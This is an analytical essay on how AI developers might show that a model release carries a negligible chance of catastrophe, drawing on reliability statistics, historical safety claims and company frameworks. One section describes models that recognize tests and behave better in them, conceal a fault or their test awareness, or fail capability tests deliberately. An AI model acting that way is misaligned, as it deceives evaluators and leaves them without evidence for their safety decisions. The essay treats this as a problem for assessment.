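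Williams and colleagues stay closest to real use. They take earlier conversations with OpenAI's models, remove the last answer and have the new model write another one. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. On average, the forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming the same rates as its predecessor, though they were more accurate where rates had changed considerably.

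Different choices of trial and failure lie behind these results:

| Source | One trial | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A query from a fixed source | An answer with dangerous information, or a choice such as seeking power |
| Angell and colleagues | An answer to a given query | An answer that an AI judge rates as harmful |
| Eshra and colleagues | An artificial prompt | An extremely long or repetitive answer |
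| Williams and colleagues | A new answer in an earlier conversation | Misbehavior of one of 20 kinds |

These trials are not releases, and their failures are not catastrophes. The developer must estimate how many users would act on a harmful answer, and how many of them would succeed, to judge how likely the answer is to lead to a catastrophe. It also needs the number of queries and some account of how failures depend on one another to estimate the risk for a whole release.

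Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not suited to the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. It is a separate question whether any method can establish a probability as low as a safety case needs.

### Risks outside the window

Feakins and colleagues think that the deployment window is the wrong unit. One reason, besides their doubts about the evidence, is that a window can leave out part of the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.05% while the developer trains the model and uses it internally, 0.1% during the window, and 0.05% afterwards because someone has stolen a copy. A safety case for the window would meet a limit of 0.1%, but the model's total risk would be 0.2%.

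It can also be unclear whether a catastrophe falls within the window. A user might get instructions for a weapon from the model on day 80 and use them on day 400. If the developer dates a failure by when the harm happens, the safety case doesn't cover this attack. It makes more sense to use the date of the model's contribution, which would bring the attack within the safety case, because the release made the attack possible.

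A defender of the window can reply that every decision covers some period, and that a fixed end date forces the developer to look at the model again. Clymer and colleagues say they deliberately concentrate on deployment, but others could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. The developer could then write one safety case for each stage and add up the risks.

That would correct the arithmetic. Feakins and colleagues would still object, because they think separate safety cases hide the connections between stages. A decision during training may create a weakness that matters during internal use, after release and after a theft. They have a good point about the evidence, since whoever assesses the release should know how the developer trained the model. But the calculation still needs a window, because a probability of failure means little without a period or a number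 of uses.

### What to settle before testing

A developer that chooses its unit and its list of hazards after seeing the test results can usually find a combination that passes. To prevent this, a regulator could require it to publish four things before testing begins:

- The trial, which should be everything that one approval permits, with a maximum number of queries and an end date.
- The failure, which should be any event above a stated severity to which the model contributes during that time, by whatever route and even if the harm comes later.
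- The scenarios it will examine and an allowance for those it has missed, with one limit for the total.
- Its assumptions about how copies fail together and how the risk changes over time.

Feakins and colleagues would probably resist a fixed list of hazards. They criticize proposals to turn safety cases into hard standards, because they think engineers should keep revising a safety case as they learn more about the system. A fixed list is compatible with revision if the developer dates each version. The developer may add a hazard at any time, but if it drops one, splits one or changes the unit, it should have to repeat the assessment.

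Williams and colleagues have tried something similar on a small scale. They registered three hypotheses in advance, fixed their definitions of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and applied the same measurements before and after the release. One hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. That limit suits common misbehavior but is too high for catastrophes, since at a billion conversations a day it would allow up to 30,000 cases daily. They made their GPT-5.4 forecasts without looking at the results, but they used a version of the method they had updated after the model's release. For a safety case, the developer would have to fix the method before the release as well.

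## Whether so small a probability can be established

After settling what counts as one deployment and one failure, a developer must still show that the failure is as improbable as claimed. All sides in the dispute need this probability, whether they rule out the failure, call it rare or weigh it by its stakes. In the shared example, the developer must show that the chance of failure is 0.1% for the whole window, or 1.1 × 10^-14 per query if queries fail independently.

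### How far testing reaches

Suppose the developer runs n independent test queries and none fails. If the true failure probability per query is p, the chance of this result is (1 - p)^n, or about e^(-np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if p were above 3/n, the test would have had a better than 95% chance of showing at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p.

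| Clean test queries | 95% upper bound on p | Expected failures in a window at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 × 10^-6 | 270,000 |
| 9 × 10^10 (as many as in one window) | 3.3 × 10^-11 | 3 |
| 2.7 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^-14 | 0.001 |

A million clean queries are compatible with 270,000 failures during the deployment. To support a probability of 1.1 × 10^-14, the developer would need 3,000 windows' worth of clean queries, which would take about 740 years to collect at a billion a day.

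Allowing a 5% chance of a misleading result is also lenient. By Bernoulli's standard of 999 in 1,000, the bound would be 6.9/n, so the test would have to be more than twice as long.

Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^-9. At that limit, the system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing one unit would have to wait over a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 units they would still wait 114 years. If the system handles ten inputs a second, its failure probability per input must be below 2.8 × 10^-15, about a quarter of the limit the AI developer needs to meet.

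Repairing the software during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed each bug from six programs as it appeared, and extrapolated the improvement. To reach the target, one program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last would take 340,000 years. The most favorable program would need 45,000 years.

The only exception they found is a system that receives inputs much faster in testing than in use. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This exception might cover a simple program for shutting a model down, but not a model that answers a billion queries a day.

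Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it in light of the results. For an observer who begins with no idea of the rate, a system that has run for time T without failing will survive a further time t with probability

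T / (T + t)

After one clean window, this observer gives the next window a 50% chance of being clean. She would need 999 clean windows, or about 246 years, to reach 99.9%. That is a third of the time the 95% bound requires, but equally impractical.

### What evidence from outside the test can add

Testing alone can't establish so small a probability, so an assessor needs good reasons to trust the system before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible reasons and found limits to each.

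A developer can point to its earlier successes. If a development method has worked n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion of it should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of working again. Ten releases without a catastrophe give 92%, and reaching 99.9% would take 998. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

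A backup also helps less than one might expect. In experiments, separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for every version. An AI monitor could similarly miss a disguised request that fooled the model it was monitoring.

A mathematical proof can contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Combining a proof with test results justifies more confidence than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

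Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought their basic message still held. They denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since this depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment detects failures. For an AI model, the equipment is often another AI model that judges the answers. Missing a random 1% of harmful answers hardly changes the upper bound, but if the judge misses every harmful answer of one kind, a clean test provides no evidence about that kind.

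Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to get as much as possible from limited prior evidence. The assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend, such as 90% confidence in a claim, and assumes the worst about everything else. As the system operates without accidents, the worst case becomes less severe. After n trials without failure, the most worrying remaining possibility is a failure probability of around 1/n, because a much higher one would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would matter less.

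*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. She needs 1,000 accident-free uses before she can put the chance of an accident on the next use at about 1 in 10,000 or less.

To apply the same method to the shared example, suppose an official is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.1% per window, and has no idea how high it is if she is wrong. The model then stays in use for further windows under the same conditions.

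| Clean windows so far | Worst-case chance of a catastrophe in the next window |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 4 (about a year) | 1% |
| 40 (about ten years) | 0.2% |

Her prior confidence greatly reduces the evidence she needs. She reaches 1% after four clean windows, while the observer who started with no opinion would need 99. But she gets this evidence by exposing the public to the risk in the early windows, when she knows least about its size. A more ambitious claim wouldn't solve this. If the developer had claimed 0.0001% instead of 0.1% and she were still 90% confident in the claim, the worst case for the first window would still be about 10%.

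Bishop and colleagues therefore approve of introducing new systems cautiously and in small numbers. An AI developer can also start with a few users, although a failure that only an unusual user would trigger may not occur in such a small group.

### When clean tests mislead

These calculations treat the tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) argues that this assumption can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. The paper's method lets the assessor include doubts about independence in the calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the conservative approach by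 finding the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of Bayesian problems.

Allowing for dependence can lead to a strange result. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, if the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor may have to become less confident as the number of successful runs grows. An invented example makes this easier to understand. An assessor wants to know whether a system fails at most once in 1,000 runs, and she considers two possibilities:

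- With 90% probability, it fails exactly once in 1,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent.
- With 10% probability, each run has a 1 in 500 chance of failing, but the test runs are so similar that they all pass or all fail together.

Her confidence that the system meets the requirement falls from 90% to 77% after 1,000 clean runs, and to 6% after 5,000. An acceptable system with independent runs would almost certainly have failed within 5,000 runs, whereas the unacceptable one only had to pass once. She could avoid this result if she had good reason beforehand to think the system might contain no fault, since clean runs would then support that possibility.

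A frontier model could also invalidate its tests by recognizing that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Kolmogorov required that the particular case have no special features. Shafer reports that Kolmogorov and his contemporaries considered this condition essential to any application of probability to the world. If a model behaves better because it can tell that it is in a test, then being a test is a special feature.

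Recognizing some tests would only weaken the evidence. If the model recognizes a random 90% of them and always behaves well in those, only the other 10% are informative, so the upper bound rises from 3/n to 30/n. The situation is much worse if the model recognizes every test that could reveal the failure. Suppose an assessor begins with these beliefs:

| Possibility | Before testing | After a very long clean test |
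|---|---|---|
| The model has no fault | 90% | 98.9% |
| It has a fault that shows in tests | 9% | practically 0 |
| It has a fault that it hides in tests | 1% | 1.1% |

The total chance of a fault falls from 10% to 1.1% and then stays there, even after a trillion more clean queries. The chance of a hidden fault rises slightly. Someone who applied the 3/n bound would think the risk was still falling toward zero.

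Measuring how often a model mentions that it is in a test would not reliably show how often it is aware of being tested, because a model that hides a fault could also hide its awareness. An assessor would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware, such as an analysis of its internal workings or proof that it lacks the dangerous capability. A poor score on a capability test is not enough, because the model might fail deliberately. Tests built from real conversations, like those of Williams and colleagues, may give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

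### When the argument is wrong

If testing can't establish the probability, the developer must rely on an argument. When the argument supports a very small probability, the chance that it contains a mistake may matter more than the probability itself.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report can only estimate P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The total probability is

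P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the reported risk is 10^-9. They assume a 10^-3 chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and a 10^-3 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over 10^-6, a thousand times the reported figure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were 10^-2, the total would be about 10^-5. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the reported figure to 10^-15 would barely change the total.

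Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how likely a serious flaw is. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. This is probably a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, since many flawed papers never attract enough attention to be retracted. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, even though a wrong dose can kill.

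"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) divides the possible mistakes in a risk estimate into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The model may omit something. The calculation may also contain an error, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

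Doubt about an argument could lower an estimate of 30% as easily as raise it, but an estimate of 10^-9 has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can give a flawless proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is less useful to an AI developer, because people have described plausible ways a capable model could contribute to a catastrophe.

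They admit that their argument might also be wrong. But even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the risk in their example would still be about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula limits how far a very small probability in a safety case can lower the overall estimate of risk. If an official thinks that a developer's argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a 10% chance of happening if it is, then the overall probability of catastrophe is at least 0.1%, however small the developer's own figure is.

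| Developer's claim for the window | Total probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001% (Borel's human scale) | 0.1% |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger has only halved the total. The developer could reduce it more by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. Independence is hard to achieve when the same team writes both arguments and relies on the same tests.

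### How confident can anyone be in a safety case?

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such a chance of error for an AI safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The assessor first checks whether the argument is logically sound, then assigns a probability to each basic claim and combines these into a probability for the top claim.

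Barrett and colleagues applied it to part of a safety case on cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. This depends on detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days, and shutting off access within one more day. For illustration, they gave these three basic claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also assigned probabilities to the assumptions that connect them.

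They combined the figures in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities, which treats the claims as independent, gave a confidence of 20%. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. By either method, each of the seven elements would need a confidence of about 99.3% to reach 95% overall, and about 99.99% to reach 99.9%. The fragment is only a small part of a complete safety case.

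These figures are low partly because of the method. Every additional claim lowers the result, so a developer that spells out its assumptions may appear less trustworthy than one that leaves them unstated. The claims are also not really independent, since the same staff and budget may support all three. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the results mainly for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

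They also suggest changing the claim itself. A developer could claim that the probability of damage above a certain amount is no more than a certain percentage, instead of stating that a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" and calculating confidence in that statement. The probabilistic claim is weaker and so easier to support, and it matches how Clymer and colleagues define a safety case.

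The official must still allow for the possibility that this claim is false. If she is 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.1%, and thinks it could be as high as 10% if the claim is false, her upper limit for the overall chance is about 0.6%. To keep the overall chance within 0.1%, the developer would have to claim a chance below 0.1% and reduce her doubt about the claim. If the developer claimed 0.05%, for example, she could give the claim at most about a 0.5% chance of being false.

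New kinds of attack make it especially hard to estimate how bad things would be if the argument failed. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can test a model for an attack they haven't thought of, so the developer relies on monitoring after release. But monitoring may miss the attack, and the developer would again have to know something about it to judge how much this matters.

### The record of negligible risks

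Another way to judge a very small probability is to check how often similar claims have been right. Scoring the people who make such claims is almost hopeless. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score. One can still check what happened after particular claims.

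Space Shuttle managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. The program lost two in 135 flights, a rate about 1,500 times higher. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million. Anyone who accepts the strong form at Borel's human scale therefore has to reject their estimate.

The flight record gave them no basis for so small a number either. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight, and 24 safe flights can only show that the probability of losing a flight is below about 12%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with decisions about AI, notes that there were "no large statistical trials to draw on". The engineers who warned against the launch also had to rely on judgment, but they did not need a precise probability to see that the danger was serious.

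Nuclear power gives a less clear result. Engineers usually express the danger as the chance of core damage per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. At least three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have severely damaged reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents would be two, and three or more would be unremarkable. If it were 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. The record is therefore strong evidence against the lower figure as an average for all reactors, though it doesn't show that an estimate for one modern design is wrong.

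Bishop and colleagues cite Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases in which assessments made before operation were badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says more generally that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong". He adds that he is not talking about human wickedness, so his point applies to honest and careful assessors too.

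Physicists have more often tried to exclude a catastrophe altogether. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. As Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. The Trinity test went ahead in 1945.

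According to a disputed story, the scientists put the chance of ignition at three in a million. That chance would be above Borel's human-scale threshold, and multiplying it by the number of people then alive would give thousands of expected deaths. By contrast, a calculation that the reaction cannot sustain itself is an argument from physical impossibility, like the ones that nuclear regulators prefer.

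The scientists had no evidence that the atmosphere would ignite, only a hypothesis that they couldn't yet rule out, and they investigated it before going ahead. The episode supports asking developers for evidence of safety at least as well as it supports Homeland Security Newswire's argument that people who warn of an AI catastrophe need extraordinary evidence. A developer that followed the scientists' example would have to do its own calculation, but no theory of AI models is comparable to the physics that Bethe and Konopinski used.

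Particle colliders provide the most detailed case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year.

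Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, over a million times the risk it was meant to establish. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and arrived at a risk below 10^-12 per year, lower than the original figure, so a flawed safety argument may still have a true conclusion.

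Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create black holes that would consume the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that such black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If that were also wrong, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers part of the possibility that an earlier one is wrong, so together they are much stronger than any one alone.

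The published analysis gives no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure below 10^-40 in a talk. It objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument would have to be below 0.15%, even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They knew of no good reason to set the chance of disaster that low, though they accepted that further independent checks could provide one.

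The collider has since operated without destroying the Earth. This and the Trinity test are both successes for exclusion, but Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies to both, since no one would have survived to observe a failure.

Some claims about very small probabilities have also held up where a failure would have been noticeable. Lotteries depend on probabilities below one in a million, which operators can trust because the draw is simple and well understood. The Bell telephone system limited its switches to three minutes out of service a year, and they reportedly stayed within that limit until a large outage in January 1990.

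A list like this can't show how often such claims are wrong, because people study cases like the Shuttle and Fukushima after something goes wrong and rarely study a bridge that engineers correctly judged to be safe. Estimating the error rate would require collecting safety claims before the outcomes were known and then following all of them. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even software engineers do not record how often a property they have "proved" turns out to be false. The 3/n bound would also limit what such a collection could show, since 1,000 claims with no errors would show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such claims are wrong.

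The list does show that careful experts can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, which is enough to reject the assumption that a flaw in the argument is too unlikely to matter.

### What evidence each position needs

To exclude a failure, a developer must show that its total probability is below the exclusion threshold, allowing for mistakes in the developer's own argument. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if the argument were flawed. For a threshold of 10^-6, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100,000. That is at least a hundred times lower than the rate of flaws estimated from retractions of medical papers, and nothing known about frontier models justifies such confidence. For a threshold of 0.1%, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1%. A developer might achieve this for one kind of catastrophe with a convincing argument that the model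 lacks the dangerous capability, backed by a second, independent argument.

Such an argument can draw on good engineering practice, as Littlewood and Strigini suggest. Efforts to avoid and remove bugs are evidence that a system may have none, but they don't directly show that it fails less than once in a given number of uses.

A developer who claims only that catastrophes are rare still needs evidence for the rate. If none of the 500 releases over ten years in the shared example caused a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 0.6% per release. That is six times the example threshold of 1 in 1,000 given by Clymer and colleagues, so even this perfect record would not confirm that the threshold had been met. Minor failures and near misses would provide evidence much sooner, but only indirectly.

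An official who weighs the risk doesn't need to show that it is below a particular level. A rough estimate may be enough for her decision, but rough estimates can differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Estimates near the top of the experts' range were at least a hundred times those near the bottom of the forecasters' range. These estimates also cover all AI over many decades, and nobody knows how much of the risk to assign to one release.

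*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes from this disagreement that governments should not base policy on such forecasts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to such worries that there is no alternative to rough, contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. The official can accept part of both views by checking whether the highest and lowest estimates she finds credible lead to the same decision. If they don't, the evidence has not settled the question, and she should not treat their average as if it had.

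## What each standard permits in a model release decision

A developer that has estimated the probability of a catastrophe must still determine whether it is low enough to release the model. Company frameworks and laws give little help. They often use numbers to define how much harm is catastrophic, but they describe how unlikely that harm must be with words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable".

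### Numbers for harm, words for probability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on risks of "severe harm" from its models, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if, for example, it could help people with only basic training make a known biological weapon. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For more dangerous "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

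OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient for the proposed deployment. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or propose other safeguards or conditions. OpenAI's leadership then decides. The framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so two members of the group could agree that the chance of severe harm is 0.1% and still disagree about whether OpenAI has minimized it sufficiently.

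This is an acceptance standard without a number. But the framework suggests some much stronger claims that a developer might make. One is that malicious users "cannot use the model to cause the severe harm" because it refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get around its refusals. Another is that the model "can't take actions that cause harm" because it lacks the necessary access. Taken literally, both claims rule out the failure, as the strong form does. The claim about refusals rests on a safeguard that can fail with any new request, so the evidence could at best show that failures are rare. The claim about access is closer to an argument from impossibility, provided the restrictions hold.

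OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. SB 53 uses similar thresholds to define catastrophic risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes blocking AI models if more than 50 people risk dying*.

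An accident that killed 500 people would count under this definition, but would fall short of the thousands in the *Preparedness Framework*. A 0.1% limit would be stricter under the legal definition because it would cover more kinds of accident. The legal definition also applies to a "single incident", so if a model contributed to 1,000 separate incidents with 40 deaths each, 40,000 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold.

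It is unclear how probable a "material" risk must be, and whether a smaller probability would count as material if the harm were worse.

For the Code of Practice, OpenAI sets its own criteria for accepting a risk. It sorts most dangerous capabilities into three tiers, considers the scale and probability of the harm remaining after safeguards, and adds "appropriate safety margins". It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". Because these criteria include both scale and probability, they resemble weighing by stakes, though OpenAI gives no formula. The company must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A developer could use this requirement to name in advance the near misses that would lead it to reopen its decision.

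The safety margin can shift the burden of proof. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This caution reverses the strong form, because the developer treats a possibility as real until it has evidence against it. It concerns what a model can do, but doesn't establish how probable a catastrophe would be.

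Other frameworks also leave the limit to judgment. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's rules at the time required governance bodies to review and approve a response plan when a model reached certain "alert thresholds". These thresholds determine when the bodies must act, but not how much risk they may accept. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies set conditions for halting development and deployment if their precautions are insufficient. The academic paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", so someone must still decide what is unacceptable.

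### A strong argument and a low risk

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework, with a third version. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version drops fixed safety levels and calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. For biological and chemical weapons, for instance, the argument would be that the models do not make small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz objects that the policy contains no gate that a model must pass before release.

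Anthropic also describes risks in words. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, rate the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. If the two ratings use the same scale, an official can tell that Anthropic considers the newer model riskier and still found the risk acceptable, but not how much the risk rose. If it rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a hundred independent releases at the new level would have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. If it rose from 1% to 2%, that chance would be 87%.

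Words can work if they are defined numerically. Aviation regulators, for example, equate "extremely improbable" with a rate of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. A bare "low" doesn't work for any of the three positions, because nobody can compare it with an exclusion threshold, add it to the risks of other releases or multiply it by a number of deaths.

Both companies also let their rivals' conduct affect their own standards. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back an unsafe model while others move forward, unless Anthropic is in the lead. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

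This reasoning compares a release with the world as it is, and it can mislead when every developer uses it. Each of five equally dangerous developers can truthfully say that its rivals account for four-fifths of the danger. A shared limit on the total danger, like the budget for 500 releases, would prevent all five from using this excuse, but neither policy contains one.

### Reviews before the release

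In 2026, OpenAI began applying the idea of a safety case before deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says new capabilities add complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

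The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. But they recommend specific thresholds for blocking models that recognize when developers are testing them, so OpenAI is willing to use fixed limits for behavior it can measure. They also call for written dissents, approval by senior leaders and a complete account of the remaining risks. Mowshowitz worries about relying on a list of risks, which can omit dangers nobody imagined.

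OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) also covers the later stages, dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that OpenAI expects its safety-case process to slow releases.

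OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, the Russian outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Approving jobs individually lets OpenAI stop one without stopping all research, but it doesn't limit the total risk across jobs.

The documents therefore judge different units:

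| Document | What one decision covers | Position it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | One deployment | An acceptance threshold without a number |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | One model and its deployment | Weighing by stakes, without a formula |
| OpenAI's September guidelines | One training run | None clearly |
| OpenAI's November account | A move to the next stage | An acceptance threshold without a number |
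| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's overall risk, every three to six months | An acceptance threshold that depends partly on rivals |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 rules | A model that reaches an alert threshold | None clearly |

None of the documents here mentions Cournot's principle, requires a developer to show that a catastrophe will not happen, or includes a running total like the budget that the weak form needs. Anthropic's periodic reports come closest to such a budget in their timing. A company that released ten models a year could cover two to five of them in each report and add up their risks, but it would need numerical risk estimates to do so.

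### One release judged three ways

The published standards leave out so much that an invented case shows more clearly what each position would permit. Suppose the developer in the shared example estimates a 10^-3 chance of catastrophe during the deployment window, with an upper bound of 10^-2. The catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. Releasing the model would let doctors use it to save 50 lives during the window.

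Each position also needs a rule for deciding:

- **Excluding the failure:** the official accepts "will not happen" at Borel's human-scale level of 10^-6 or below.
- **Counting it as rare:** a regulator keeps the chance of any catastrophe in 500 releases within 1%, which gives each release a share of 2 × 10^-5.
- **Weighing it by its stakes:** the official compares expected deaths with the lives the release would save.

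The probabilities, deaths and lives saved are all invented.

| Estimate 10^-3, upper bound 10^-2 | Exclude it | Count it as rare | Weigh it by its stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the safety case may make | None that the catastrophe will not happen | About 1 in 1,000 comparable releases would end in catastrophe, and perhaps 1 in 100 | The release carries 10 expected deaths, and perhaps 100 |
| Missing evidence | A good argument that the model lacks a fault without which the catastrophe cannot occur | Reasons to think the releases are comparable, and estimates for the others | Evidence that narrows the range, and an independent check of the 50 lives |
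| Decision | Refuse to treat the catastrophe as excluded | Refuse, because the release would use up 50 shares of the budget | Wait, because the estimate favors release and the upper bound opposes it |
| Condition for a later release | A total probability of 10^-6 or less, allowing for mistakes | A probability within one share | An upper bound below 1 in 200 |
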